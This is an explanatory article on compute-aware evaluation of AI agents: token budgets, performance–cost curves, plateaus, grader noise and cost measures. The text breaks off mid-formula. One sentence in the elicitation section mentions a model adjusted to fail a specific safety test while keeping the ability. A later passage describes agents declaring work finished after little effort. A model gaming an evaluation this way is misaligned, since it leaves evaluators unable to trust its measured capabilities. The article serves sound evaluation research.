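# Compute-Aware Evaluation of AI Agents: Comparing Elicitation Techniques with Performance–Cost Curves

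## Why an AI agent's score depends on how much it may spend

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, running commands or calling other tools and reading the results until it submits an answer or is stopped. Researchers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a grading rule, and usually report only the share of tasks solved. That share depends on both the model and how much computation the agent was allowed to use. Compute-aware evaluation reports performance and computation together, normally as a curve of performance against cost. This matters most to people who test models for dangerous abilities and people who compare ways of building agents.

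### One task, two budgets

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice, and an agent has to find and fix the fault in the shop's code. It gets a copy of the code, a command line, and a set of automatic checks that pass once the double charge is gone. A language model only turns text into more text, so a program called the scaffold (or "harness") has to give it the task, run its commands, return the output and repeat the cycle. The model reads and writes in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word, and providers bill by the token. The tester sets a budget, the most the agent may spend on the task, which can be measured in tokens, money or hours. Here it is 200,000 tokens.

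A run is one attempt from start to stop. In this run, the agent uses 90,000 tokens reading files, then edits the code that retries failed payments and runs the checks, which fail. It has just started on a second idea when its token count reaches 200,000 and the scaffold ends the run, so the agent scores zero.

Suppose the tester now allows a million tokens, and the first 200,000 go exactly as before. The agent's second idea is also wrong, but while trying it, the agent sees in the logs that every double charge falls within a minute of midnight. It traces the charges to a scheduled job that starts twice, removes the duplicate, and passes the checks after using 640,000 tokens. The model and the scaffold are the same in both runs. A tester who stopped after the smaller budget would have wrongly recorded that this agent cannot fix this fault.

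Real tests produce the same result at a much larger scale. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a simulated computer network, The Last Ones, on which an agent must carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the attack on a budget below 30 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million tokens, every model would have looked incapable of finishing.

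### Why a failed test may prove little

If the agent repairs the shop, that shows it has the skill, leaving aside cheating and memorized solutions. A failure is weaker evidence, because how much it counts against the agent depends on how likely a capable agent was to pass. As a made-up example, suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent has the skill, and that an agent without the skill always fails. If a skilled agent would run out of budget nine times in ten, a failure lowers the tester's estimate only slightly, to about 47%. If a skilled agent would fail only one time in ten, a failure lowers the estimate to about 9%.

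Elicitation is the work evaluators do to get a model to perform as well as it can. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* includes techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, improving its scaffold, generating several answers and choosing one, and having groups of model instances criticize each other's work. Most of these use more tokens than a plain query, so elicitation is hard to separate from spending in practice.

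Safety evaluators have particular reasons to try to elicit a model's full abilities, which METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, gives in its elicitation guidelines. Someone could steal the model, or download it if the developer releases it openly, and then fine-tune it (train it further) on examples of the work they want done. Even if nobody can get the model itself, the many users of a widely deployed system will try prompts and tools that the evaluator never thought of. A developer may also have adjusted the model to fail the specific test while keeping most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes that kind of gaming harder.

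The argument about budgets can be put more exactly. Let $S(b)$ be the share of tasks that an agent solves within budget $b$. If the tester credits a task from the moment the agent first solves it, then more budget can only add solved tasks:

$$S(b) \le S(b') \quad \text{whenever } b < b'.$$

A score at budget $b$ is a lower bound on what the same agent would reach with a larger budget. How loose the bound is depends on the curve. If $S$ was still climbing when the test ended, the agent would have solved more tasks with more tokens, but nobody knows how many more. If the curve had reached a plateau, where extra spending adds little or nothing, the tester has some reason to believe that the budget was large enough to show what the agent can do.

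*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a plateau can come from the test setup, such as a cap on the number of turns, a timeout, or a scaffold that handles long histories badly. A flat curve therefore shows only the limit of this model in this scaffold under these rules, and a better technique might still raise the score. A longer run can also lower the score if only the last answer is graded, because some agents find the right answer and then replace it with a wrong one. McFadyen and colleagues saw this switch to wrong answers most strongly on a set of medical questions.

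One way to give the agent a fair chance is to set its budget to at least twice what the human labor for the task would cost, as METR (2024) proposes in the evaluation protocol published alongside its guidelines. If an engineer would need four hours at $75 an hour to fix the shop, the agent would get at least $600 worth of compute. This rule of thumb doesn't show whether the curve has flattened by then, but the budget does grow with the size of the task.

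### Three causes of a higher score

Suppose a leaderboard lists agent P at 40% and agent Q at 55%. Q may have a better model or a better technique, such as a scaffold that keeps more useful notes. Or it may use the same model and scaffold as P but run for five times as long. Any of these could produce the same two scores, but a better model would show progress in the field, whereas anyone with P could reproduce the longer run by paying for more compute.

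*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) has a notation that makes the problem easy to see. What a test measures is

$$A(\mathcal{M}, \pi; D, I, E, H, B),$$

the expected success rate of model $\mathcal{M}$ under protocol $\pi$ (the procedure by which it works toward an answer), given the tasks $D$, the information $I$ that the solver can see, the environment $E$, the harness $H$ and the budget $B$. A better model is a change in $\mathcal{M}$. A better technique changes $\pi$ or $H$, and more spending changes $B$. A leaderboard entry is the value of $A$ at one setting of everything. To find out why Q beats P, somebody would have to run each model with each technique at each budget, which makes eight combinations, and the leaderboard contains two of them. Nor is it safe to assume that the effects simply add up, since a better model may get more out of the same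 extra tokens.

Two other papers reach the same view by defining what an evaluation tests. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) includes token and query limits in the description of the system being tested, along with its tools and settings. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats the scaffold as part of what a test measures and warns that a restrictive scaffold can limit the result.

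Knowing how many tokens each agent used can sometimes rule out extra spending as the cause of a higher score. On *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design the physical layout of analog circuits, GPT-6 Astra had a mean score of 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, and GLM-5.3 had 0.48 with 34.5 million. Extra spending cannot explain Astra's lead, because GLM-5.3 used about three times as many tokens.

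In other cases, the budget explains most of a gap that looked like a difference in technique. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) examines Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out at a command line. At the default time limit, OpenAI's models scored much higher in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, than in Terminus-2, a plainer scaffold. When the researchers extended the time limit, most of the gap closed. They take this to mean that Codex made the models faster rather than more capable. Speed is useful, but a reader who saw only the scores at the default limit would have mistaken it for greater capability.

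An early attempt to separate the causes is still instructive, although its models are long obsolete. In March 2024, METR (2024) ran a series of agents on 195 fairly easy tasks, with 500,000 tokens per task. METR intended this budget to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would use, and the agents' success rates had flattened by then. With the simplest scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI had post-trained to follow instructions solved 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, and had the agent generate eight possible actions at every step and take the one that a separately trained model rated highest. These changes raised the score to 38%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in this last agent raised the score by about as much as post-training had. The experiment does not separate the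 causes completely, because choosing among eight actions works by using more compute at each step.

### Who pays, and when

Three kinds of computation contribute to an agent's score. One is training compute, which the developer uses to produce the model. The developer pays for it once, before release, and everyone who later runs the model benefits.

Adaptation compute is the compute used to improve an agent after its initial training but before it starts the task, for example by fine-tuning it on similar tasks or trying many prompts to find a good one. Whoever wants the improvement pays for it, which could be the developer, an evaluator, a company with a particular use in mind, or someone who has stolen a copy of the model.

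Run-time compute, also called "test-time" or "inference" compute, is the compute an agent uses while it works on a task. Whoever runs the agent pays for it again on every task and every repeated attempt.

For someone who adapts an existing model and then uses it on $n$ tasks, the outlay is

$$C_{\text{adapt}} + n\,c_{\text{run}}.$$

Suppose fine-tuning costs $5,000 and cuts the run-time cost of a task from $10 to $5 without changing the success rate. The savings cover the cost of fine-tuning after 1,000 tasks. A company with only one fault to fix would do better to skip fine-tuning and pay for a longer run.

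The border between training and adaptation depends on which version of the model one starts with. For a customer who received the finished GPT-4, OpenAI's post-training was part of training, but METR had access to the raw version and could measure the improvement from post-training separately. The kinds of compute can also partly substitute for one another. AISI's elicitation protocol cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have.

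Evaluators pay for the run-time compute used in their tests, which gives them a reason to keep budgets small. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, lists cost control among its design principles. It leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

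### From elicitation guidance to curves

METR's guidelines of March 2024, part of a collection labeled version 0.1, set out a procedure for giving an agent a fair chance. Evaluators first improve the agent on practice tasks, then run the real test and sort the failures. A "spurious" failure, such as a run cut short by a wrong token or time limit, has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Evaluators must fix such failures or count the run as a success. A "real" failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, counts against the agent. "Tradeoffs" lie in between, as when an agent checks each step so carefully that it uses up its budget. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method and described its recommendations as informed guesses.

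METR worried that testers spend too little. Four months later, in *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) criticized agent builders for spending a great deal without reporting it. A model's answers vary from one call to the next, so calling it several times can by itself raise accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues found that this simple repetition could beat elaborate agents on a set of programming problems at lower cost. Unless comparisons control for cost, they argued, researchers have an incentive to build extremely expensive agents just to top a leaderboard. They proposed plotting accuracy against dollars. METR had already included a similar plot, of success against token budget, in an appendix.

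*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, November 2024) extended this discussion to regulation. It lists adequate elicitation among the assumptions behind safety claims that cite evaluations.

In 2026, McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested models on seven benchmarks and recommended that evaluators report capability as a function of run-time compute, state the rules of the test explicitly, and compare generations of models over the same range of budgets. AISI says that it now tests frontier models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines inference scaling as the performance gain from larger token budgets or more reasoning effort. It notes that inference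 scaling matters more for agents, but does not cover agent evaluations.

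## How a performance–cost curve is built from test runs

A tester can draw a whole curve from one set of runs with a high budget cap, without running a separate experiment for each budget. This works as long as the scaffold logs how much the agent had spent each time it submitted an answer.

### From run logs to a curve

Suppose the tester gives the agent five fresh attempts at the online shop's double-charging fault, each with a cap of 10 million tokens. Four runs pass the checks, after 0.4, 1.2, 3 and 8 million tokens. The fifth uses all 10 million and never passes. To find the score at a smaller budget, the tester counts the runs that had already passed by that point:

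| Budget (tokens) | Runs that have passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 million | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 1 million | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 2 million | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 5 million | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 10 million | 4 of 5 | 80% |

McFadyen and colleagues write this procedure as a formula. Run $i$ has a final credited score $s_i$, which on a pass-or-fail task is 1 if any submitted answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The curve for a single run is

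$$S_i(t) = s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The run contributes nothing before $\kappa_i$ and its full score from then on. The curve for the whole set is the average over all $N$ runs:

$$S_{\text{agg}}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i(t).$$

The failed run contributes zero at every budget, but it still counts in $N$. If the tester dropped it, the curve would reach 100%.

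On tasks with partial credit, the formula can understate what a run had achieved by a given point. Suppose a run submits an answer worth 0.5 after 1 million tokens and a better one worth 0.6 after 9 million. Its final credited score is 0.6, first reached at 9 million, so the formula gives it zero at 5 million even though it already had an answer worth 0.5. Crediting the best score reached by each point would come closer to what a smaller cap would have produced. On pass-or-fail tasks, the two methods give the same result.

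Researchers who compare optimization algorithms were drawing similar curves before language-model agents existed. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), which describes a platform for such comparisons, distinguishes two ways of reading them. A vertical cut fixes the budget and reads off the score, and a horizontal cut fixes a target score and reads off the cost of reaching it. In the shop example, a vertical cut at 1 million tokens gives 20%, and a horizontal cut at 60% gives 3 million tokens. Hansen and colleagues prefer the horizontal cut because costs can be compared as ratios. Reaching the target ten times faster has a definite meaning, whereas a score twice as good may be slightly or enormously harder to reach. But the vertical cut is the natural one for a safety evaluator who wants to know what somebody with a given budget could do.

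When a curve never reaches the target, the horizontal cut shows only that reaching it takes more compute than the runs used. One remedy in COCO is to simulate restarts by drawing logged runs at random until one succeeds, then adding up the compute used by every run drawn. For the shop runs, this averages 5.65 million tokens per success, with 3.15 million used by the successful run and 2.5 million by the failed runs drawn before it. As Hansen and colleagues warn, the average depends on when failed runs stop. If the fifth run had stopped after 2 million tokens, the average would have been 3.65 million.

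### The slope at the cap

The shop agent reached 80% at 10 million tokens, but a reader also needs to know whether the score was still rising. McFadyen and colleagues measure this with the slope at the cap,

$$g_{\text{cap}} = \frac{y(\text{cap}) - y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10}(2)},$$

where $y(x)$ is the score at budget $x$. The numerator is the gain from the last doubling of the budget. A doubling covers about 0.301 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so dividing by $\log_{10}(2)$ converts the gain into percentage points per tenfold increase. For the shop agent that is $(80-60)/0.301$, or about 66 points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues treat anything below 1 point as a plateau, and describe the threshold as a convention.

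The 66 points are a local rate and can't be a forecast, since the agent has only 20 points left to gain.

Curves like this usually have a logarithmic cost axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so 1 million to 10 million tokens takes up as much room as 10 million to 100 million. One reason is that on a linear axis running to 10 million, the successes at 0.4 and 1.2 million would be crowded near the left edge. The other is that performance often rises roughly in a straight line on a logarithmic axis, a pattern that many studies of test-time scaling report, according to METR's July 2026 review of ways to measure agent capability.

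A rising straight line on this logarithmic axis still means that each further point takes more tokens than the last. If every tenfold increase in tokens adds 20 points, the first 20 might take 9 million extra tokens and the next 20 would take 90 million. On a linear axis, the same data would look like a plateau. How flat a curve looks depends on the axis, so it is better to compute the slope than to judge it by eye.

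Five runs on one task give only a rough curve. The score can move only in steps of 20 points, so the slope at the cap has to be 0, 66, 133 or some higher multiple. If the run that passed at 8 million tokens had passed at 4.9 million, the score at the cap would still be 80%, but the slope would be zero. The curve's height is also uncertain, since a standard 95% confidence interval for four successes in five runs goes from about 38% to 96%. Every point on the curve comes from the same five runs, so the errors are correlated, and a lucky set of runs makes the whole curve too high even if it looks smooth.

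More tasks help, though less than the number of runs suggests, because five runs on an easy task may all succeed, and the tester then learns little more than from one run. The number of tasks also affects how many successes it takes to cross the 1-point slope threshold. McFadyen and colleagues made five runs per task for each model under each feedback rule. At that rate, on a benchmark of 100 tasks, one success in the upper half of the budget adds 0.2 points to the score and about 0.7 to the slope, which is still a plateau. They used only 12 tasks from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, so one such success there adds 5.5 to the slope, which is enough to change a "plateau" to continued growth.

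McFadyen and colleagues also calculate the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, from the budget at which the score first exceeds 5% to the plateau, or to the cap if there is no plateau. For the shop agent, the score rises from 20% at 0.4 million tokens to 80% at 10 million, an average of 43 points per tenfold increase. Because this average uses more of the curve, it is less sensitive to one late success, but it is also less informative about what happens at the cap.

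### True and artificial plateaus

A turn limit can produce an artificial plateau. Suppose the shop test allowed only 100 turns, and the agent used about 30,000 tokens per turn. No run could then use much more than 3 million tokens. The success at 8 million would disappear, and the curve would stay at 60% up to the cap of 10 million. Its slope at the cap would be zero, even though the agent would have solved the task in another run if the scaffold had let it continue.

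A timeout does the same thing in minutes instead of turns. A context limit caps how much text a model can take in at once, and a long run eventually exceeds it. In the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, the scaffold replaced earlier turns with a summary written by the model whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens. This lets a run continue, but the summary may leave out a detail that the agent needs later. If performance plateaus soon after the first summaries, they may be the cause.

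Agents also stop on their own. METR (2026) ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as little time as possible, and found that they often declared the work finished after little effort. METR's scaffold therefore prompted them to continue until they reached a large token limit. Without these prompts, the curves would have flattened where the agents stopped.

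Some scaffolds stop runs early to save money. McFadyen and colleagues used a "repetition guard", which usually ended a run when the agent made at least three submissions in a row without using other tools in between, and a second model judged them equivalent. When the agents got no feedback on their answers, the guard ended 92% of runs on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, all runs on the medical benchmark HealthBench, and about two-thirds on TerminalBench, where the rest ran out of tokens. The HealthBench curve extends to 10 million tokens, but no run without feedback lasted that long. The flat part of the curve is based on the assumption that the agents would have kept repeating themselves.

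That assumption is reasonable, because an agent that has given the same answer three times after a prompt to consider a different approach probably has few other ideas. But a different scaffold might have led it to a new one, and McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that the guard may be stricter in some domains than in others.

The simplest safeguard is to report how many runs were still active at each budget, as medical researchers do underneath survival curves. For the shop agent, that would be four runs at 1 million tokens, two at 5 million and one at 9 million. If nearly all the failed runs ended well before the cap, the tester should be able to find the reason in the logs, and can then relax the limit responsible and repeat a few runs. New successes would show that the plateau was artificial, but if none appear, the tester has ruled out only that limit as the cause.

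A report of a plateau should also give its height, even when the plateau is real. On The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, the curves for the oldest and newest models that McFadyen and colleagues examined both flattened before the cap. They think the older model, Sonnet 4.5, had reached the limit of its abilities, while the newer one, Mythos Preview, was already completing a high share of the steps.

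Readers of published scores usually can't make any of these checks. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that report results on the benchmarks they used, including papers, developers' model documentation and leaderboards. Of these, 42 gave no token budget, 47 no time limit and 57 no turn cap. Readers can't tell whether those tests had no such limit or the source left it out.

In a companion paper to the COCO work on performance, Hansen, Tušar and colleagues (2016) treat the stopping rule as part of the algorithm under test. In their experience, numerical optimization software often stops too early by default, and evolutionary software (which improves solutions by repeated variation and selection) often stops too late. They add that algorithms can be compared only up to the smallest budget any of them received. The same applies to agents. If P ran to 3 million tokens and Q to 10 million,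 their curves can't be compared beyond 3 million.

### One long run or a separate run for each budget

The small-budget scores so far all come from runs with a larger budget. The 20% at 1 million tokens is the share of runs that had passed by that point in a test that allowed the agent 10 million. Would the agent also score 20% if its budget were only 1 million?

That depends on whether the agent plans around its budget. An agent that knows it has 10 million tokens might use the first 2 million to read the shop's code and write a test that reproduces the double charge. If the same agent were told it had only 1 million, it might immediately try the most likely fix. The long runs would then understate what it can do on a small budget. METR notes that the two methods are comparable only if each run depends on what has already happened in it and not on expectations about the future, such as how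 the answer will be graded.

The same problem came up in optimization. Tušar, Hansen and Brockhoff (2017), in *Anytime Benchmarking of Budget-Dependent Algorithms with the COCO Platform*, point out that reading performance at every moment of a run assumes that the total budget doesn't affect the algorithm's behavior. This usual method is unsuitable for the algorithms that do adjust to their budget.

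Hiding the budget from the agent should make the two methods agree apart from chance, but the test then no longer measures how well the agent can use a budget it knows about, as a person normally would. METR says that agents, and the humans they are compared with, should ideally be told both their budget and the scoring rule, and that nobody knows how large the effect is in practice.

If each budget is several times the last, separate runs at every budget use only moderately more tokens than the longest run alone. Runs capped at 1, 3 and 10 million tokens use at most 14 million in total, 40% more than the cap on the longest run. Hansen and colleagues recommend a similar sequence for repeated experiments, with budgets in the proportions 3, 10, 30, 100, 300. The resulting curve has only a few points, and because each comes from different runs, the score can fall from one budget to the next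 by chance. It can also fall because longer runs actually lower performance, which a best-so-far curve cannot show.

A check that uses less compute is to make separate runs at one small budget and compare their scores with those of the long runs cut off at that budget. If the scores are close, the tester has some reason to use the long runs for the rest of the curve.

### The best answer and the last answer

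The formula counts a run as successful from the moment it first submits a correct answer, whatever the agent does afterwards. This is fair if somebody can tell that the answer is correct. In the shop example, the automatic checks show this, and the owner can stop the agent as soon as they pass. For a medical question there may be no such check, leaving a user who receives six different answers with no obvious way to pick the right one.

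Suppose that in the run that found the fix at 1.2 million tokens, the agent had no access to the checks and replaced the fix with a wrong one at 4 million. The agent still reaches 80% at the cap if each run is scored on its best answer so far, but only 60% if each run is scored on its current answer. The gap between the two curves is the most that a perfect checker could add by choosing among the answers already submitted.

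Oracle feedback, where the agent is told whether each answer is correct, removes this gap because the run ends at the first correct answer. But it gives the agent a checker that it may not have outside the test. McFadyen and colleagues tried scoring only the first or last submission in their runs without feedback. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, but not on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents that found a correct answer kept it. A small pilot suggested that a language model choosing among the submissions could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks. Any tokens used by such a selector belong in the cost of the technique.

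Which curve to report depends on the use. An attacker trying to break into a server can easily tell when an attempt has worked, so it makes sense to count only the best answer. Doing the same for medical advice would be misleading, because a patient may not be able to tell which answer is best.

### How noise inflates a best-so-far curve

Crediting the best result also rewards luck. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, the score is a training time that varies slightly between measurements. Suppose an agent keeps trying changes that have no effect, so the true time stays at 85 seconds, and the measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. On average, the best of 10 measurements will be about 0.5 seconds too fast, the best of 100 about 0.75, and the best of 1,000 nearly a full second. The record keeps improving by smaller and smaller amounts, much as it would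 if the agent were making real progress.

This happened in METR's runs with two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1. Both appeared to improve the training time, but the gains over the starting point vanished when METR measured their final solutions again, even though it had asked the agents to confirm promising ideas with eight measurements each. For its corrected curves, METR re-ran every solution with claimed progress more than 40 times, along with the three best intermediate solutions from each $500 of spending. Fresh measurements work because the luck that got a solution selected does not carry over to them. They also add to the cost, and METR notes that intermediate scores are hard to obtain when checking a solution is expensive.

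COCO has a defense for noisy problems that takes less compute. After $t$ evaluations, it takes the first percentile of the most recent $\lceil \ln(t+3)^2/2 \rceil$ solutions' values, which is close to the best of them. After 1,000 evaluations, this covers the last 24 solutions. A lucky measurement drops out as new ones arrive, whereas an ordinary record of the best value would keep it forever.

Noise can come from the grader as well. On pass-or-fail tasks the danger is a wrong answer that the grader accepts. If it accepts each wrong answer with probability $p$, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $n$ attempts is

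$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

McFadyen and colleagues measured how often a language model grader accepts wrong answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. They compared its grades with those of two stronger models and found that it had accepted 1 of 2,186 wrong answers, or about 0.05%. At a rate of 0.05%, the chance of at least one false success is about 0.5% in ten wrong attempts and about 4.9% in a hundred.

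Their grader was much noisier on HealthBench, which gives partial credit. Its scores typically differed from the stronger models' consensus by 0.24 on a scale where full marks are 1, with errors about equally common in both directions. These errors cancel when averaged over many submissions, as McFadyen and colleagues argue, but the credited score on HealthBench is the highest that any submission in the run received, and taking the highest score favors upward errors. With three equally good answers and independent errors of that size, the highest score would be about 0.2 too high. The real inflation is probably smaller, since a grader is likely to make similar mistakes on similar answers. Regrading the selected answer with a different grader would show how large the inflation is.

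## What counts as cost

The curves so far have had tokens on the cost axis, but a tester could also count arithmetic operations, dollars, hours, turns or attempts. In its July 2026 review, METR lets the axis stand for money, tokens or time. The choice of measure can change which of two techniques appears to have the lower cost.

### Tokens

An agent's total token count is usually much larger than the length of its history. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the scaffold sends it the whole history again on every turn. Suppose the agent repairing the online shop starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and works for 40 turns. Each turn adds 2,000 tokens to the history: 500 written by the model and 1,500 of command output. The first request contains 2,000 tokens and the fortieth contains 80,000. Over the whole run the model reads 1.64 million tokens and writes 20,000, although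 the final history is only 82,000 tokens long.

McFadyen and colleagues put total tokens on their cost axis, counting input, output and reasoning. This total includes the tokens an agent rereads when its history is long, but it counts a token the model is reading for the fortieth time the same as a new one. With prompt caching, providers store the processed history for a while and charge much less to reuse it. Anthropic's *Pricing* page for November 2026 gives four rates per million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5: $4 for ordinary input, $5 for input that is also stored in the cache, $0.20 for reading from the cache, and $20 for output. The corresponding rates on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, from late 2026, are $10, $12.50, $1 and $50.

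At these prices, the same 40-turn run of 1.66 million tokens would cost:

| Model | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $17.40 | $3.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $13.92 | $1.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $6.96 | $1.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.17 | $0.04 |

Caching also changes how the models compare. GPT-6 Astra costs 25% more than Fable 5.2 without caching and 86% more with it. The Claude figures assume that each request comes within five minutes of the last. If the agent waits ten minutes for a test to finish, the short-term cache expires, and on Opus 5.5 the tester pays $5 per million tokens to store the history again instead of $0.20 to read it.

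The mix of reading and writing matters too. On Opus 5.5 without caching, a technique that reads 950,000 tokens and writes 50,000 costs $4.80. One that reads 500,000 and writes 500,000 costs $12 for the same million tokens. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) gives the cost of a query as

$$c = \alpha_1 n_I + \alpha_2 n_O,$$

where $n_I$ and $n_O$ are the numbers of input and output tokens and the two $\alpha$s are their prices. It observes that many providers charged the same for both. For all the models in the table, output now costs five times as much as ordinary input.

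Total tokens particularly distort comparisons between one long run and several short ones. Replacing the 40-turn run with two separate 20-turn runs leaves the number of turns and the 20,000 output tokens unchanged but cuts total tokens from 1.66 million to 860,000. The long run uses nearly twice as many tokens, but on Opus 5.5 with caching it costs only 17% more ($1.11 against $0.95). A comparison at equal total tokens therefore penalizes long runs more than a comparison at equal dollars.

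Counting only output tokens avoids this repetition. Output also takes most of the time in a typical request, since a model can read its input in parallel but has to write one token after another. Arena, which ranks agents on tasks that users bring to its website, publishes output tokens per task alongside price. But this count excludes everything the model reads, so an agent that loads every file in the shop's code can have the same count as one that searches for the right file. Output tokens are also easy to confuse with total tokens. McFadyen and colleagues describe the usual limit for Humanity's Last Exam as 64,000 "total" tokens in one place and 64,000 "output" tokens in another. The difference is small for a single short question, but the 40-turn run uses 83 times as many total tokens as output tokens.

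The amount of text in a token varies between models. According to MetaCTO's *Claude API Pricing 2026*, a guide from a software vendor, a million tokens hold about 750,000 words on older Claude models and 555,000 on version 4.7 and later. If those figures are right, the newer models need about 35% more tokens for the same document, so an equal token budget covers less text.

### Arithmetic operations

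Counting floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic a model performs, comes closest to measuring the physical work. A model performs roughly two operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each number learned in training that it uses for that token. A model with 200 billion active parameters thus does ten times as much work per token as one with 20 billion. FLOP counts don't change when a provider changes its prices. Researchers also measure training in FLOP, so it is the natural unit for comparing training with run-time compute. However, outsiders can't calculate FLOP for most leading commercial models because the developers don't publish the number of parameters.

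Even an accurate count of active parameters can mislead customers about price. *AI Agents That Matter* gives the example of a chart that Mistral published to promote its models, which used active parameters as a proxy for cost. The chart showed Mixtral 8x7B with about as many active parameters as Llama 2 13B, but Mixtral cost twice as much on the compute provider Anyscale in June 2024. One likely reason is that Mixtral uses only some of its parameters for each token, while the provider has to keep all of them in memory.

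### Time, turns and attempts

Elapsed time matters to anyone waiting for the result, and to an attacker with limited time. It doesn't account for parallel work, since ten runs side by side take about as long as one but cost ten times as much. It also depends on which service the tester buys. Anthropic sells Opus 5.5 at half price for batches of requests that can wait, and at double price in a "fast mode" that produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly, so the same tokens can cost $1, $2 or $4. Under a time limit, a tester who pays for speed also gets more work out of the model, much as Codex did on Terminal-Bench.

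Turns are easy to count and cap, but they vary widely in size. In the 40-turn run, the last request is 40 times as long as the first. A turn limit also favors agents that combine several commands in one turn. McFadyen and colleagues converted published limits to tokens by measuring how many tokens their own runs had used when each limit would have applied. On SWE-Bench Pro, 250 turns came to about 16 million tokens, an average of 64,000 per turn. The conversion would be different for an agent with a shorter history.

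A limit on queries to the model has the same weakness. *Optimizing PyTorch Inference with LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes agents that speed up machine-learning code with a budget of 300 queries per task. Those queries cost more than $25 for every task in one set and more than $50 for every task in another. An advantage of query counts is that a tester can often work them out before the run starts.

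The number of attempts is a convenient unit for techniques that start again after a failure, but a short attempt counts the same as a long one. A comparison can also match the limit per attempt without matching the total. The PyTorch experiments compared one run of 300 queries with the best of at least four earlier METR runs of 300 queries each, so METR's agents had at least 1,200 queries in all. Differences between scaffolds can be even larger. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports a $22,000 experiment in which the cost of identical tasks varied by a factor of 33 across agent configurations.

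### The case for dollars

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues argue that whether to measure cost in dollars depends on who will use the evaluation. A researcher comparing designs has good reasons to avoid dollars, because prices change and a large provider may be able to charge less for the same computation. A company choosing an agent for its product wants to know what it will pay. Active parameters and FLOP are only proxies for that cost, and if every developer picks the proxy that makes its own model look good, the comparisons become useless. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that Mistral chose its proxy this way. They don't consider changing prices a defect for the company's purposes, since a price cut can change which agent it should buy.

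Measuring cost in dollars also lets us compare agents that use different models. Hugging Face reports that on Online Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, the agent Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and solved 40% of tasks, while SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171 and solved 42%. Token counts alone would not have shown the size of this cost difference. Comparing agents with human workers also requires a common unit, and METR's review suggests dollars.

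Critics of dollar axes can reply that a price reflects a company's decisions as well as its costs. It includes a profit margin, or sometimes a loss the company accepts to win customers. Price lists also have jumps that don't correspond to any jump in computation. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 for longer ones, so a request of exactly 100,000 tokens costs one cent, and adding a single token raises it to five. On a curve drawn in dollars, the task would seem to have suddenly become harder. Price isn't a guide to how new a model is, either. On OpenAI's rate card from late 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol costs twice as much as GPT-6 Sol. Someone running a stolen or openly released model on their own hardware doesn't pay list prices.

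This objection is weaker when the techniques use the same model. Kapoor and colleagues found that LATS, an agent that searches through alternative solutions to a programming problem, cost over 50 times as much as a simple strategy of retrying with more randomness. Almost all of both costs came from calls to GPT-4, so they expect the ratio to hold if prices change. It does hold if every rate changes by the same factor, but cache prices have not changed in proportion to other prices. Reading from the cache costs a tenth of the input price on most Claude models, a twentieth on Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Fable 5.2. Each reduction makes techniques that reread a long history cheaper relative to the rest.

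### Records that let others recompute the cost

A tester doesn't have to settle the argument if the logs support several units. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing input and output token counts along with dollar costs, and they built a web page on which readers can enter current prices and see the comparison change. With caching, two counts are no longer enough. The cost of a request is now

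$$c = p_{\text{in}}n_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{write}}n_{\text{write}} + p_{\text{read}}n_{\text{read}} + p_{\text{out}}n_{\text{out}} + \text{fees},$$

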